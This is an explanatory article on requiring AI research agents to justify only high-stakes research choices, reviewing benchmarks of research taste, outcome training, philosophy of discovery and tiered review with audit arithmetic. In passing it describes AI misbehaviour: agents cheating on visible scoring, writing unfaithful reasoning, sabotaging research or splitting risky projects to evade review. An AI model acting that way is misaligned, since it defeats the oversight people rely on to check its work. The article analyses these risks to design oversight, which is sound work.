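# Requiring AI systems to explain only their high-stakes research choices

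## AI systems that choose what to research

A proposed rule for automated research would require AI systems to explain only their high-stakes research choices. Before starting a project that was dangerous, expensive or hard to undo, a system would have to give reasons that a qualified person could check. It could do cheap, low-risk exploration without giving reasons. The proposal responds to AI systems' recent ability to choose what to research. Until a few years ago, researchers mostly used machine learning to carry out studies that people had chosen. Language models can now propose an experiment, write and run the code for it, read the results and decide what to try next, and they can continue this way for days.

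A research direction is a choice of what to investigate next. It may be a single experiment, such as retraining a small model on cleaner data, or a programme that occupies a laboratory for years. Somebody has to choose before the results exist, and many of the options will disappoint. Research taste is the skill of picking problems and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. Scientists acquire much of it by doing research and seeing what happens, and they often can't put all of it into words. A supervisor may correctly tell a student that an idea won't work but struggle to give an argument that would convince a sceptic.

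Developers can try to teach a model to choose research ideas by training it on what experts say, such as reviewers' comments, ratings, and written arguments for and against an idea. The model then learns to give the sort of reasons that experts give, and it picks up their blind spots too. Alternatively, developers can use outcome training, which trains the model on how research turned out and rewards it for picking the idea that succeeded, whatever reasons anyone gave at the time. Outcome training could in principle make a model better than experts at choosing ideas, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on whether an expert foresaw it. But nothing in this training requires the model to choose for reasons that a person would recognise.

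### Measuring taste against experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the most direct measurement of how well models make research choices. It compares 20 language models with human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their benchmark covers only the last two. They give the model a problem, and it decides how to investigate it.

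Two agents divide the work, because a model that writes excellent code could easily be mistaken for one with excellent research taste. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in ordinary language and never writes or sees the code. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, turns the description into a program, runs it and reports the numbers. It has no information about whether a human or a machine is giving the instructions. The Researcher uses the report to design the next experiment, and the cycle repeats.

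Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks include curating training data, fine-tuning existing models and defending models against hostile prompts. In a sample task that they published but did not use, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts unseen text as accurately as possible. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Time that the Researcher spends thinking while the processor is idle does not count towards the 40 hours.

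For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than the average expert's result, but with only two or three experts per task, it doesn't show how well the best researchers in the field would do.

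The headline measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = (processor hours the expert needed to reach score *s*) ÷ (processor hours the model needed to reach score *s*)

Here *s* is the lower of the two final scores, so both sides have reached it. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score at hour 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score the expert reached at hour 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over repeated runs and over tasks. When a model is much stronger or weaker than the experts, the two researchers compare it with a reference model closer to its level and then convert the result.

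Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need roughly 17 hours of computing to get where the best expert got in 40. The interval is wide because results varied enormously from task to task, and its lower end is close to parity. The model refused one of the eight tasks, and scoring everyone on the other seven gives a multiplier of 2.25. The multiplier measures speed, so 2.3 does not mean the research was 2.3 times as good. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, salary included.

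Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023, and has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration.

It is less certain how far this carries over to real laboratories, because every task comes with a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. It put none in the top class, which required at least one component with no precedent in the literature. The human submissions didn't reach that class either. So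 far the models have mostly tuned and recombined known methods, using less computing than experts need.

### Training on how research turned out

Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress. Other groups have trained models for taste deliberately. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to predict which of two papers had more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and then gave its prediction. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For each pair, the training algorithm sampled a group of answers and made the model more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average.

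That reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a muddled argument that leads to the right paper earns as much as a careful one.

The best version, built on a 30-billion-parameter open model, picked correctly in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. That was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a strong general model, which scored 81.6%. More importantly, the trained model's accuracy held up on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, at 83.1%. Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, trained the same way from a 4-billion-parameter model, to train two models that propose ideas. They rewarded each proposal according to how often the judge chose it over the same model's other attempts. A panel of three other language models chose the larger trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version about four times in five. But nobody carried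 out the ideas, and citations are a rough measure of value, since an important paper can take years to collect them.

The result of an experiment is a cleaner signal. In an earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and labelled each pair with the method that had won on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. The system picked the winner 77% of the time on 1,585 pairs that included newer work, while GPT-4.1 without the training performed close to chance.

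Human experts were also close to guessing. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them vote on each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A seven-pair margin is thin, and picking the best-performing expert on each topic in hindsight raises the human figure to 60%. Still, anyone asked to review this system's choices would have had trouble doing so by judgment alone.

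Wen and colleagues also tried to train the model to give reasons. They had GPT-4.1 write arguments, kept only those that had led to the right answer, and trained on these. Accuracy fell to about 48%. They suspect that the arguments were poor, which is plausible because a model that guesses will often be right for bad reasons. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got better results with better material. They gave a small model example arguments from GPT-5 and from published papers, then rewarded it for correct predictions. It reached 71.35% while writing out its reasoning, against 77.1% for a version trained to give only the answer. On that evidence, giving reasons lowers accuracy by about six percentage points, and better training may shrink the gap further.

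Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their system "functions as a black-box" and gives people little beyond a ranking of ideas. They tested whether it relied on crude shortcuts, for instance by attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. The system held up well, but they could not rule out that it relied on subtler shortcuts.

### Where the systems choose badly

AI systems did much worse in other tests. In a project led from Princeton University, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations", described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and one or more of the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They did this for two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents handled all the engineering,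 but the graders gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' opening ideas were sensible and resembled the researchers' early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

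Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their known position in the debate over self-improving AI could have influenced the study. The conflict with TasteVal is also smaller than it looks. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, somewhat below the experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed most of the same failings as Opus 4.8 when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one run with it.

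In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) reconstructed 20 decisions from the files of working biology laboratories, gave each agent the records that existed at the time, and had it commit to a next step. Opus 5.5 took part, so the results can't be explained by the use of an older model. It met 40.5% of the grading criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something was and 21% on criteria about choosing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

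The agents seem to have had the knowledge they needed. In one task, four of the five agents designed the experiment that the laboratory had put first, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Hints of this kind reversed all five failed decisions on which the researchers tried them. These results call for some caution because each agent ran only once per task, the test treats one laboratory's decisions as the right answers, and Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, sells such tasks.

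Feedback probably explains part of why Opus 5.5 beat experts in TasteVal but did so poorly in LabBench. In TasteVal it proposed about 24 experiments per run and could see a score for each submission, so a bad choice did little harm and the model could learn from it. In LabBench it had to commit once. Large and irreversible projects look more like LabBench.

AI systems may be even weaker at choosing the problem itself, which TasteVal leaves out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Agents wrote the proposals after reading the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. The six models included light ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and an idea that nobody pursued isn't necessarily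 bad. However, expert reviewers who did not know which texts were AI-written gave their lowest marks to the proposals that matched no human paper.

### Records and explanations

A record is an automatic log of what a system did, and it need not include any reasons. A system that chooses research poorly can leave records as tidy as those of a system that chooses well. An explanation gives reasons for a choice in a form that a qualified person can check before the work goes ahead.

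The TasteVal set-up keeps the code, settings and reports needed to reproduce each submission. Jaffe and Sherburn also have an automated monitor read every proposed experiment before it runs. The monitor rejects a proposal that is too vague to carry out, that specifies programming details or file layout, or that would reveal the test data. The Researcher is told to describe what to run and why, but leaving out the reason is not grounds for rejection.

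In an invented case based on their sample task, a system is selecting web text in nine languages. For its twelfth experiment, it removes every Korean page shorter than 200 tokens and adds Basque text to fill the gap. The log contains the list of pages, the code, the random seed, the 2.8 hours of processor time and a small improvement in the score. Someone could repeat the run from these files but couldn't learn from them why the system picked Korean over Japanese, why it set the cutoff at 200 tokens, or what result would have led it to abandon the idea.

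An AI system might explain that short Korean pages in this collection are mostly menus and cookie notices, so removing them should reduce the error on Korean without raising it on the other languages, and that the pages should go back in if Korean doesn't improve. A reviewer could open fifty of the short pages to see whether this description is right before the experiment uses any processor time. That would check the argument, but not whether it was the system's actual reason for the choice, which a model's written reasoning can misrepresent.

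The same gap appeared in one of the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent supplied a single script that reproduced every result in its paper, but one grader, David Africa, still judged that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

The lack of an explanation hardly matters for the Korean pages, because the run took only a few hours on one processor and restoring the pages undoes it. But a system could use the same unexplained judgment to commit a year's computing budget or start work on a dangerous virus, and then a log would help only after the money was spent or the harm was done. Yet requiring a system to justify everything may make it choose less well, judging by the six-point penalty that Mule and colleagues found. This raises the question of when such a system should have to give reasons.

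## Explaining every choice, or judging only by results

Two rules would be simpler than requiring an AI system to explain only its high-stakes research choices. The system could give reasons for every experiment, however small, so that someone can check them, or it could investigate whatever looks promising without explaining its choices, and people would judge it by what it finds. Few people defend either rule in its pure form. The arguments for both come mostly from writing on related questions, such as how to train AI systems and how scientists justify their claims, so applying them to research directions involves some analogy.

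### The case for explaining every choice

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, set out an early version of this view in the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Outcome training is one way of supervising outcomes, since only the final result counts. Supervising process means breaking a task into steps that people understand and checking the reasoning at each one. Engineers had not watched a series of similar telescopes succeed, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

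Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred supervising process for two reasons. First, for some work, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, good data on outcomes is hard or impossible to get. Second, any score is only a stand-in for what people want, so a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the score than to do the work. They admitted that the history of machine learning mostly favours judging by results. In image recognition and language, systems trained end to end on results replaced more structured ones and did much better. Mule and colleagues' forecasting model, which was more accurate when it gave only its answer, fits that history. One reader of the Ought essay replied that people have limited time for supervision and might better use it to specify the outcome they want.

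More recently, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that good results can hide bad reasoning. They ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. A language model then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning, marking where an agent formed a hypothesis, gathered evidence or revised a belief. In 68% of these transcripts, the agent gathered evidence and carried on without using it. The agent revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scoring the answers can't detect such failures, and that developers should train the reasoning itself.

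Their figures also offer some support for judging only by results. Agents ignored evidence most often on the routine computational tasks, in 82% of transcripts, yet some of their best scores came on tasks of this kind. So reasoning that looks bad doesn't always produce bad results. Poor reasoning may matter more on harder problems. On two kinds of task that required forming and testing hypotheses, an agent had a less than 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts, so one correct answer was a poor guide to the next. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much older than the leaders in TasteVal, and current systems may reason better.

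Another argument for explanation concerns accountability. Human scientists can't fully explain their thinking either, and their colleagues accept this. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that AI should be treated differently because a scientist who keeps giving unreliable explanations loses credibility, the profession can exclude one who commits misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. An AI agent has no reputation or career to lose, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its choice.

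This is a good reason not to give an AI system the benefit of the doubt that a senior colleague would get, but a weaker reason to demand explanations. If the system's answers may be unfaithful and it faces no penalty for false ones, asking for more answers won't create trust. Mo herself relies mainly on automatic records of what agents did and the purpose of each change, and reserves full human review for high-stakes claims. She also wants a particular person to be responsible for verifying each AI contribution, so that reputation and sanctions apply to someone they can influence. An explanation can still help if it makes claims that a reviewer can check without trusting the system, such as the claim that short Korean pages are mostly menus.

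Supporters of universal explanation can also object that problems would concentrate in whichever projects are exempt. If cheap projects need no explanation, a system rewarded for fast progress benefits from keeping its projects cheap or making them look cheap. A system sabotaging the research would also face the least scrutiny on those projects. Mo cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which cheating was 43 times more common when agents could see how the tests would score them. Those agents were exploiting scoring code rather than a review policy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

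Small choices can also add up. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from 2026, warns that minor departures from a researcher's judgment compound when agents work alone for days. In branching research, one uncaught error can invalidate everything built on it, and deeper errors are harder to trace. The agenda therefore calls for tools that show which approaches an agent took and why, and which ones it left unexplored. Cutting Korean pages shorter than 200 tokens does little damage, but a few hundred such cuts could produce a language model with poor Korean without anyone having decided that it should. The agenda also raises the possibility of sabotage spread across many agents, with no single action that looks wrong. Reviewers who saw only the large projects would miss it, and those who read every explanation separately might too.

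A light version of the rule appears in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that searched for better neural network designs. For each hypothesis, the agent had to cite a specific earlier result or say the idea was its own extrapolation. The requirement measurably changed the agent's behaviour, but it still allowed hunches as long as the agent labelled them.

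The obvious obstacle to requiring an explanation for every choice is the amount of reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action when agents carry out long sequences of actions. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that ten thousand AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day, and that a thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that.

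But reviewers would only have to read the explanations. Suppose that each agent proposes 24 experiments a week, about as many as Opus 5.5 proposed in one TasteVal run, and that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. Ten thousand agents would then need 40,000 hours of review a week, which Lermen's thousand readers could provide. So the rule is possible at that scale, but it would require one full-time reviewer for every ten agents. Ten minutes is not long to assess an unfamiliar experiment, though, and faster agents would soon need more reviewers.

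### The case for judging only by results

The opposing view starts from how people make discoveries. The philosopher William Whewell wrote in 1840 that a discovery begins with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace, and that developing and testing it come afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers later widely accepted that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it.

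Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, gave this distinction the names that philosophers still use. The context of discovery is how a thinker actually comes to an idea, and the context of justification is the set of grounds on which other people can accept it. Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and that the scientific genius "has never felt bound to the narrow steps" of logic. People justify an idea by building what he called a rational reconstruction, an orderly chain of reasoning that stands in for the real one. A mathematician's published proof, for example, may look nothing like how the mathematician found the theorem, but in Reichenbach's view that is no objection to the proof.

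The chemist August Kekulé said he had discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accept the structure because the evidence supports it, regardless of how he arrived at it. If human scientists may follow hunches they can't defend, the argument goes, an AI system should be free to do the same, because people can test the result whatever its origin.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applied this reasoning to neural networks, whose workings people generally can't interpret. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected to their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed. The mathematicians then found which measurements affected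 the predictions most and used these to form a conjecture. They found exceptions to it, refined it and proved the following theorem for every hyperbolic knot *K* (a large class of knots):

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, slope is a number calculated from the measurements the network singled out, vol and inj describe the volume and narrowness of the space around the knot, and *c* is a constant. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a faulty network could have wasted the mathematicians' time without making the theorem false.

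Duede's other example comes from geophysics. A neural network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the existing theory did. Researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that had been left out of the theory. The argument for revising the theory rested on those measures and how well they predicted aftershocks, so nobody had to know how the network worked.

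Duede accepts, however, that a network's opacity matters when people treat its output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. So he defends only unexplained exploration, and his position is closer to the tiered proposal than to a rule of never asking for reasons.

Some developers already give research agents a good deal of freedom. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a supervisor system had instructions not to suggest research questions, redirect the agents or impose overly complex reporting standards. The agents still needed approval for their directions, and the supervisor was supposed to keep records and hold each agent to its approved direction for at least 60 steps. The 60-step rule could help with a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their agents, which dropped sensible ideas after small tests.

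### What a test of the result leaves out

Judging an AI's choices only by results requires someone to test those results. Mathematical results can be checked by proof, but Mo describes a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, far more than people could review. If 1% of them exploit quirks in the data, the laboratory could spend months on effects that don't exist. A finished paper can also hide how its results were produced. Mo cites Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who studied two automated research systems and found that cherry-picked benchmarks and selective reporting were easy to overlook in the final paper, and that detecting them required the logs and code. This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that the systems should have explained their choices beforehand.

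A correct solution may also fail to deepen anyone's understanding, and might even get in the way of it. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find new scientific insights, starts from this concern. Addressing it calls for a higher standard for results, which a reviewer could apply after the work is done.

The more serious gap is that Reichenbach's distinction concerns whether to believe an idea, while researchers choose a direction before there is any result to test. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan named this decision the context of pursuit. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, extended the idea from theories to experiments. Whether an experiment is worth running depends on how much people could learn from it, how likely they are to learn it, and its downsides, including expense and moral hazards. Fischer's main example is the particle collider,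 which can set a field's agenda for decades and which physicists debate in detail before anyone builds it.

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, put the decision into a formula:

worth of pursuing an idea = expected value of what people learn − expected practical cost

Both terms are averages over the three ways a project can end (people accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided), weighted by how likely each ending is. As an invented example, suppose a project costs 2 units however it ends, and that accepting the idea is worth 10 units, rejecting it is worth 1 and remaining undecided is worth nothing. If a system puts the chances at 20%, 50% and 30%, it calculates an expected gain of 2.5 units, which is 0.5 more than the project costs. If the true chances are 10%, 60% and 30%, the expected gain is only 1.6 units, which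 is 0.4 less than the cost. Even if the laboratory tests the idea perfectly, the test doesn't correct the estimate used to choose the project.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues separate the risk of believing something false from the risk of pursuing the wrong thing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, sometimes shows a stable structure in a region that has none. Experiments can expose the mistake, but by then a laboratory may have spent months on research based on it.

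Their formula leaves out ethics for simplicity, and the argument for judging only by results accounts for harm even less. If researchers make a virus more contagious and it escapes, a correct finding doesn't make up for the harm. The finding may add to the danger, because other people can use it.

A defender of results can reply that people should judge the system's record over many choices, much as a funder backs a scientist whose hunches have been right before. Duede likewise thinks that a network's past accuracy is enough to guide exploration. This reply works well when choices are frequent, similar and need few resources. A system that picks two dozen small experiments in a week soon builds a record, and each failure wastes only a few hours of computing. The reply is weak for large or dangerous projects, because few of them will be in the record, success on small projects may not carry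 over to them, and a single failure could outweigh all the earlier gains.

*Sins of Inquiry* (DiMarco and Khalifa, 2021) also lends support to asking for reasons at this stage. It bases its account of which research is worth pursuing on whether people can criticise the pursuit, and a choice given without reasons is hard to criticise. Reichenbach's rational reconstruction suggests how a system that works by hunch could supply reasons. The system could choose an experiment in a way nobody can follow, then build a separate case for it that a reviewer could check. But a system with a hidden aim could also build a sound case for an experiment it chose for another reason.

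The argument for judging only by results is therefore strong for cheap, harmless projects and weak for the rest. That favours a tiered rule, provided that people can tell the two kinds apart and that the unexplained projects don't cause the problems that supporters of universal explanation expect.

### Where the positions disagree

Much of the dispute comes down to questions of fact:

1. Do tiered rules work where people already use them? Regulators, research funders and AI developers all ask for more justification when more is at stake. Supporters of tiers expect this experience to carry over to AI systems that choose their own research.
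2. What does a required explanation cost, and what does a reviewer learn from it? People who would judge only by results expect worse choices and plausible stories. The other two positions need explanations to reveal errors that a record would not.
3. Can anyone judge a project's stakes in advance, meaning how much harm, cost or irreversible change it could bring and how likely that is? Only the tiered view depends on this, since the other two rules treat every project alike.
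4. How often do projects that looked safe produce dangerous findings? If it happens often, cheap exploration is not as harmless as the tiered view assumes.
5. Can a system avoid review by dividing a large project into small ones, or by describing a risky project as routine? Supporters of universal explanation expect this wherever there is an exemption. Supporters of tiers have to show that someone would notice.
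6. Can a major decision safely rest on earlier work that nobody explained? The tiered view assumes that people can check the early results when the decision arrives. Supporters of universal explanation think that by then the errors will be too deep to find, while those who judge by results think that testing the findings again is enough.

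## Explaining only the high-stakes choices

The tiered proposal demands an explanation before work starts only when a project's stakes are high. Everything else goes ahead with just a record.

The best argument for tiers is that they should improve the review of dangerous projects as well as spare harmless ones from it. People who have to approve everything start to approve without reading. Anthropic and Perplexity both named this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness when they responded to a US government consultation on AI agents. A reviewer with two proposals to read in a week is more likely to notice a problem in one of them than a reviewer with two hundred.

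Letting a system run small experiments without explaining them can also produce the evidence it needs to justify a larger project later. A system may start with a hunch it can't defend, test it in twenty small experiments, and then use the results to support a proposal for a large project. If the laboratory had required reasons at the outset, the system would have had to make some up or drop the idea. And if giving reasons makes a system choose less accurately, as Mule and colleagues found, requiring them only for high-stakes choices limits that loss of accuracy to the few projects where a check is worth it.

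### How a project moves through the tiers

The system first describes what the project will do, which data, equipment and materials it needs, how much computing it will use, and what it can access while it runs, such as the internet or a laboratory robot. This description contains no argument for the project and only has to be complete enough for someone to rate.

A rater then assigns the project to a tier. The rater can be a person, a written rule or another model, but it shouldn't be the system that proposed the project, since training may have rewarded that system for getting projects approved. A simple rule might put a project in the high tier if it needs more than 1,000 processor hours, involves a pathogen, changes software that other people rely on, or does something nobody can undo. The rater also puts unclear cases in the high tier.

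The rater has to rate the project itself, because a broader category can include projects with very different stakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) sorts uses of AI agents into four levels by the likely consequences of failure, and puts research assistance in the second lowest, alongside scheduling. That may be fair for an average research assistant, but it would put the Korean web pages and an attempt to make a virus more contagious in the same level. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) takes the more useful approach of basing permission on the action and its setting rather than on a general score for how autonomous a system may be.

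Low-tier work starts immediately, within fixed limits. *Discovery Foundation Models* outlines a scheme in which low-risk code runs automatically under caps on computing and network access, while sensitive data, scarce materials and physical instruments can require explicit authorisation. The caps make the rater's job easier, because an experiment that stops at 40 processor hours can't grow unnoticed into one that uses far more computing. The system keeps a record throughout. Mo suggests that such records link each conclusion to the data and experiments behind it, so that if someone finds an error in an early result, the software can flag everything built on it.

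High-tier work cannot start until the system has explained it and a reviewer has made a decision. *Discovery Foundation Models* lists what the reviewer should see: the exact intervention, the expected outcomes, the uncertainty, the alternatives, the risk and the conditions for stopping. A system that wanted a year of computing for a new kind of language model would have to state what improvement it expected, how sure it was, which approaches needing less computing it had decided against, and what result would make it stop. The reviewer could approve the project, refuse it, or ask for a small trial first.

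Reviewers also pick some low-tier projects at random and examine them as if they were high-tier. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, work out how large such a sample has to be. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, to find out whether anyone understands it. That is a test of human understanding of existing work, and the choice of direction is only one of the things it might touch on, but the arithmetic carries over:

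chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Here *r* is the share of projects that would fail a review and *n* is the number that reviewers examine. If 5% would fail, 14 audits give about an even chance of finding a failure, 45 give a 90% chance and 90 give 99%. So a modest sample can show that the rater is often wrong, though it will probably miss a single dangerous project. Bodkin and colleagues add two safeguards that a tiered system could copy. Auditors may drop a case they picked on suspicion if it looks harmless, but not one picked at random. The people being audited also get too little notice to prepare.

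Finally, a project can change tier after it starts. If it reaches its computing cap, needs a new material or produces a result far outside what anyone expected, it pauses and goes back to the rater. Re-rating makes it reasonable to begin research on a rough estimate of the stakes, since nobody knows in advance everything a project will find.

### When an explanation is worth demanding

The threshold between the tiers can be derived from a comparison of what review prevents with what it costs. For a given project, let

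- *p* be the chance that the project is harmful,
- *L* the loss if a harmful project goes ahead,
- *s* the chance that review catches a harmful project,
- *c* the cost of explaining and reviewing,
- *f* the chance that a good project is lost because of the requirement, and
- *V* the value of a good project.

If the laboratory runs the project without asking for an explanation, it can expect

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*

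If it asks, a good project survives with probability 1 − *f*, a harmful one slips through with probability 1 − *s*, and the laboratory pays *c* either way:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *V* − *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* − *c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the laboratory gains by asking when

***s* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *V***

The product *p* × *L* is the project's stakes, so the left side is the part of the stakes that review can remove. The right side is the loss that review causes: the hours spent, plus the good research that never happens because a reviewer turned it down or the system couldn't put a sound hunch into words.

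The table applies the rule to two invented projects. It measures every value in units worth one hour of an expert's time.

| | Small data-filtering experiment | Year-long training programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 20% | 2% |
| Loss, *L* | 5 | 50,000 |
| Chance that review catches it, *s* | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of review, *c* | 4 | 40 |
| Chance of losing a good project, *f* | 5% | 5% |
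| Value of a good project, *V* | 20 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | 0.5 | 500 |
| Expected cost of asking | 4.8 | 285 |
| Ask for an explanation? | No | Yes |

Although the small experiment is ten times as likely to go wrong as the large programme, reviewing it would waste more than four hours of expert time. For the large programme, requiring an explanation has an expected loss of 285 units, of which 245 come from the risk of rejecting a good project. If reviewers rejected 10% of good programmes instead of 5%, the total would rise to 530 units and the explanation would no longer be worth requiring. A laboratory with overly cautious reviewers might therefore gain more by replacing them than by adjusting its threshold.

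The rule also lets the rater skip the hardest estimate, *p*, when the possible loss is small enough. Since *p* can't exceed 1, review can never prevent more than *s* × *L*. If that is less than *c*, no explanation is worth demanding, however likely the project is to fail. For example, if a four-hour review catches half of all harmful projects, it isn't worth doing for any project that could lose at most 8 units. A laboratory can often keep the possible loss that low by capping a project's computing, materials and network access. These caps limit wasted money but not the harm from dangerous knowledge, which a cheap experiment can also produce.

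If reviewers can't tell harmful projects from good ones, *s* falls towards zero and the rule no longer requires explanations, even when the loss would be enormous. The project could still be dangerous, so the laboratory needs some other protection, such as tighter containment or a ban. *s* probably depends on the question. The experts Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI methods would win, but a biologist may find it much easier to see that an experiment could make a virus more contagious.

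The calculation treats each project separately, so it would pass several hundred small cuts to the Korean data one by one, even if together they ruined the model's Korean. It also can't justify the random sample, since by definition most of the sampled projects aren't worth reviewing for their own sake. Reviewers use the sample to check whether the rater's estimates of *p* and *L* are accurate, which matters because all the other decisions depend on those estimates.

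### Why review time is scarce

Suppose that a laboratory's AI systems propose 1,000 projects and that a proper review takes an expert four hours. Reviewing all of them takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Suppose instead that the rater puts 28 projects in the high tier and that reviewers also examine a random 5% of the other 972:

4 × (28 + 0.05 × 972) ≈ 306 hours

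One person could do that in under eight weeks. This saves about 92% of the hours, but the figure doesn't show whether the rater picked the right 28. The random sample takes nearly two-thirds of the remaining time, so a laboratory that doubled the sample to 10% would need about 501 hours. These totals exclude the time spent on rating. A person who spent six minutes rating each project would add 100 hours, which is a reason to leave most of the rating to a rule or a model.

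A saving of this size matters because AI systems can produce research far faster than people can read it. Lermen also projected how the ratio of what 10,000 AI researchers write to what 1,000 people can read would grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of AI researchers grew at the same rate while the number of human readers stayed fixed, the ratio would rise from about 10,000 in September 2026 to about a million in September 2030. The projection leaves out software improvements, which would widen the gap.

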